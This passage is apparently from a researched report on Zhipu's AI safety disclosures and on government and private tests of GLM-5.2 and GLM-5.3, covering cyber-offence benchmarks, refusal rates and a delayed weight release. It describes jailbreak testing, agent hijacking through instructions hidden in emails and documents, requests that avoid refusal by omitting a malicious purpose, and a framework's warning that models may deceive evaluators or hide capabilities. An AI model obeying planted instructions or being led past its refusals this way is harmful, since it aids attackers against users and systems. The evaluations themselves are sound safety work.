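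The count covers only published results, and SemiAnalysis said that its failure to find a result did not prove that nobody had run a test. It also gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent does not measure how far Chinese companies lag behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but they also release smaller models and variants, which would lower their percentages under the same rules.

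In 22 of the 31 cases, the results were not available at launch. This delay matters more for Zhipu than for a company that keeps its weights private, because Zhipu cannot recall a released model.

SemiAnalysis also found that China's binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. In September 2026, a Chinese standards committee updated the country's AI safety governance framework, which warns that models may deceive evaluators or hide their capabilities. According to SemiAnalysis, the update imposes no duties linked to capability. Zhipu can therefore follow Chinese law without publishing what it promised at Seoul.

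### How capable testers found GLM-5.2

Two government institutes tested GLM-5.2 after Zhipu released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US one, completed its assessment on 8 July. It used two main cyber tests:

- ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of possible attack capabilities it achieves.
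- CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and the score is the percentage solved.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the extra filters their developers normally add. The results therefore compare what the models can do, and the American models' public versions would refuse more of the work.

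CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same conclusion with a different set of 70 short tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with little security experience to tasks for experts with more than ten years of it.

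GLM-5.2 did less well in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

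AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models. A long attack run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

Irregular, a private security company, also found substantial hacking ability in GLM-5.2. It ran a downloaded copy of the model on short technical tasks, longer attack scenarios and a search for new flaws in real software. Its paper, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reports that the model did best on the short tasks, where it solved three that required several steps and a change of approach after a first attempt failed.

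CAISI finished its tests 22 days after the weights became public, too late to affect the release, but its findings could help defenders prepare.

### When GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious cyber requests seems at first to conflict with a result from SaferAI. SaferAI did test the model, although it has no known rating of the company, and found that it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. (Dual-use biology is work that could help either medicine or weapons development.)

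For cyberattacks, the wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. CAISI's requests each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, while the ten exploit-building tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused did not. A user who wants help with an attack can leave out the purpose. AISI also reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

Refusing all such tasks would hinder security professionals, who build attacks to find out which flaws need fixing. American developers can instead check who is asking and monitor use through their own servers, but Zhipu can do this only for its paid service.

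CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, but many more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result therefore indicates weak refusals but does not show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would for someone who had downloaded it. Part of the gap may therefore come from the filters rather than from how well Zhipu trained the model to refuse.

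CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, and even the most effective one tended to make the model's answers to cyber requests less detailed. CAISI did not test a copy with its refusals removed, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking well in CAISI's tests. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each scenario, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American models. A rater relying on Zhipu's publications would have missed these favourable results.

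### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Zhipu handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, warning that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the delay was needed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench and worked with vetted security partners before releasing the weights.

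This was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2 and a change from earlier in the year, when Zhipu said in a survey that it commissioned no external testing. It came too late to affect the July grade.

The delay resembles the halting procedure in the Seoul commitments, but Zhipu had not published a threshold beforehand. Outsiders cannot tell which result led to the delay or what result would have kept the weights private permanently. Zhipu also announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests it did not expect the tests to stop the release.

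Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from its own benchmark. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the results on 29 September. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic wrote that "a meaningful threshold has clearly been crossed", but this was not a threshold that Zhipu had set.

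Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and outsiders cannot easily repeat its test because the benchmark is internal. If Anthropic ran each task once, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Mythos Preview six times, which is too few to say which model is better. But Zhipu's decision to delay releasing the weights supports the broader finding that GLM-5.3 was much more capable than its predecessor.

### Chinese monitoring

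Chinese organisations also test models for severe risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, runs a monitoring platform that covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The platform tracked models from 15 leading developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

Wagner and Lindblad (2026) write the regular briefs in Concordia's newsletter. Its headline finding in May 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, its headline findings were that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings describe developers as a group, so they do not show how GLM models compare with others.

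The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also runs regular safety tests. It works with the AI Industry Alliance, the consortium behind the Chinese industry commitments, to get companies to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that these tests have identified high risks in Chinese models but that CAICT anonymises most of the results. CAICT could therefore have found a serious problem in a GLM model without the public learning which company was responsible.

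### Which findings are independent

Several raters report the same missing document. The table separates them from those that tested models.

| Rater | Result for Zhipu | Would a published framework change it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's list | No framework in March or December 2025 | Yes |
| The Midas Project | Probably an F, February 2025 | Yes, if it graded Zhipu again |
| SaferAI's framework study | Not scored, 2025 | Yes, Zhipu could then get a score |
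| SemiAnalysis's count | No separate figure reported, October 2026 | Only if it included results for a named model |
| CAISI | Mixed safeguards in GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber, July 2026 | No |
| SaferAI's model test | No refusals by GLM-5.2, August 2026 | No |

METR's entry, the probable F from The Midas Project and much of Zhipu's low Safety Frameworks grade in the index all reflect the same fact, that Zhipu has not published a framework. They confirm that fact, but together they are no stronger evidence of unsafe conduct than any one of them alone.

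The model tests provide evidence that does not depend on Zhipu's disclosures. CAISI and AISI used different tasks, and both compared GLM-5.2's cyber skills with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which makes an error by either institute less likely. Both institutes belong to governments that compete with China in AI, but any resulting bias would more obviously affect how they describe the safeguards than whether their separate hacking tests agree.

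Most of these tests concern cyberattacks against a single model, GLM-5.2, or cyberattacks carried out with it. They provide much less evidence about biological risks, and the published results for GLM models include very little about loss of control.
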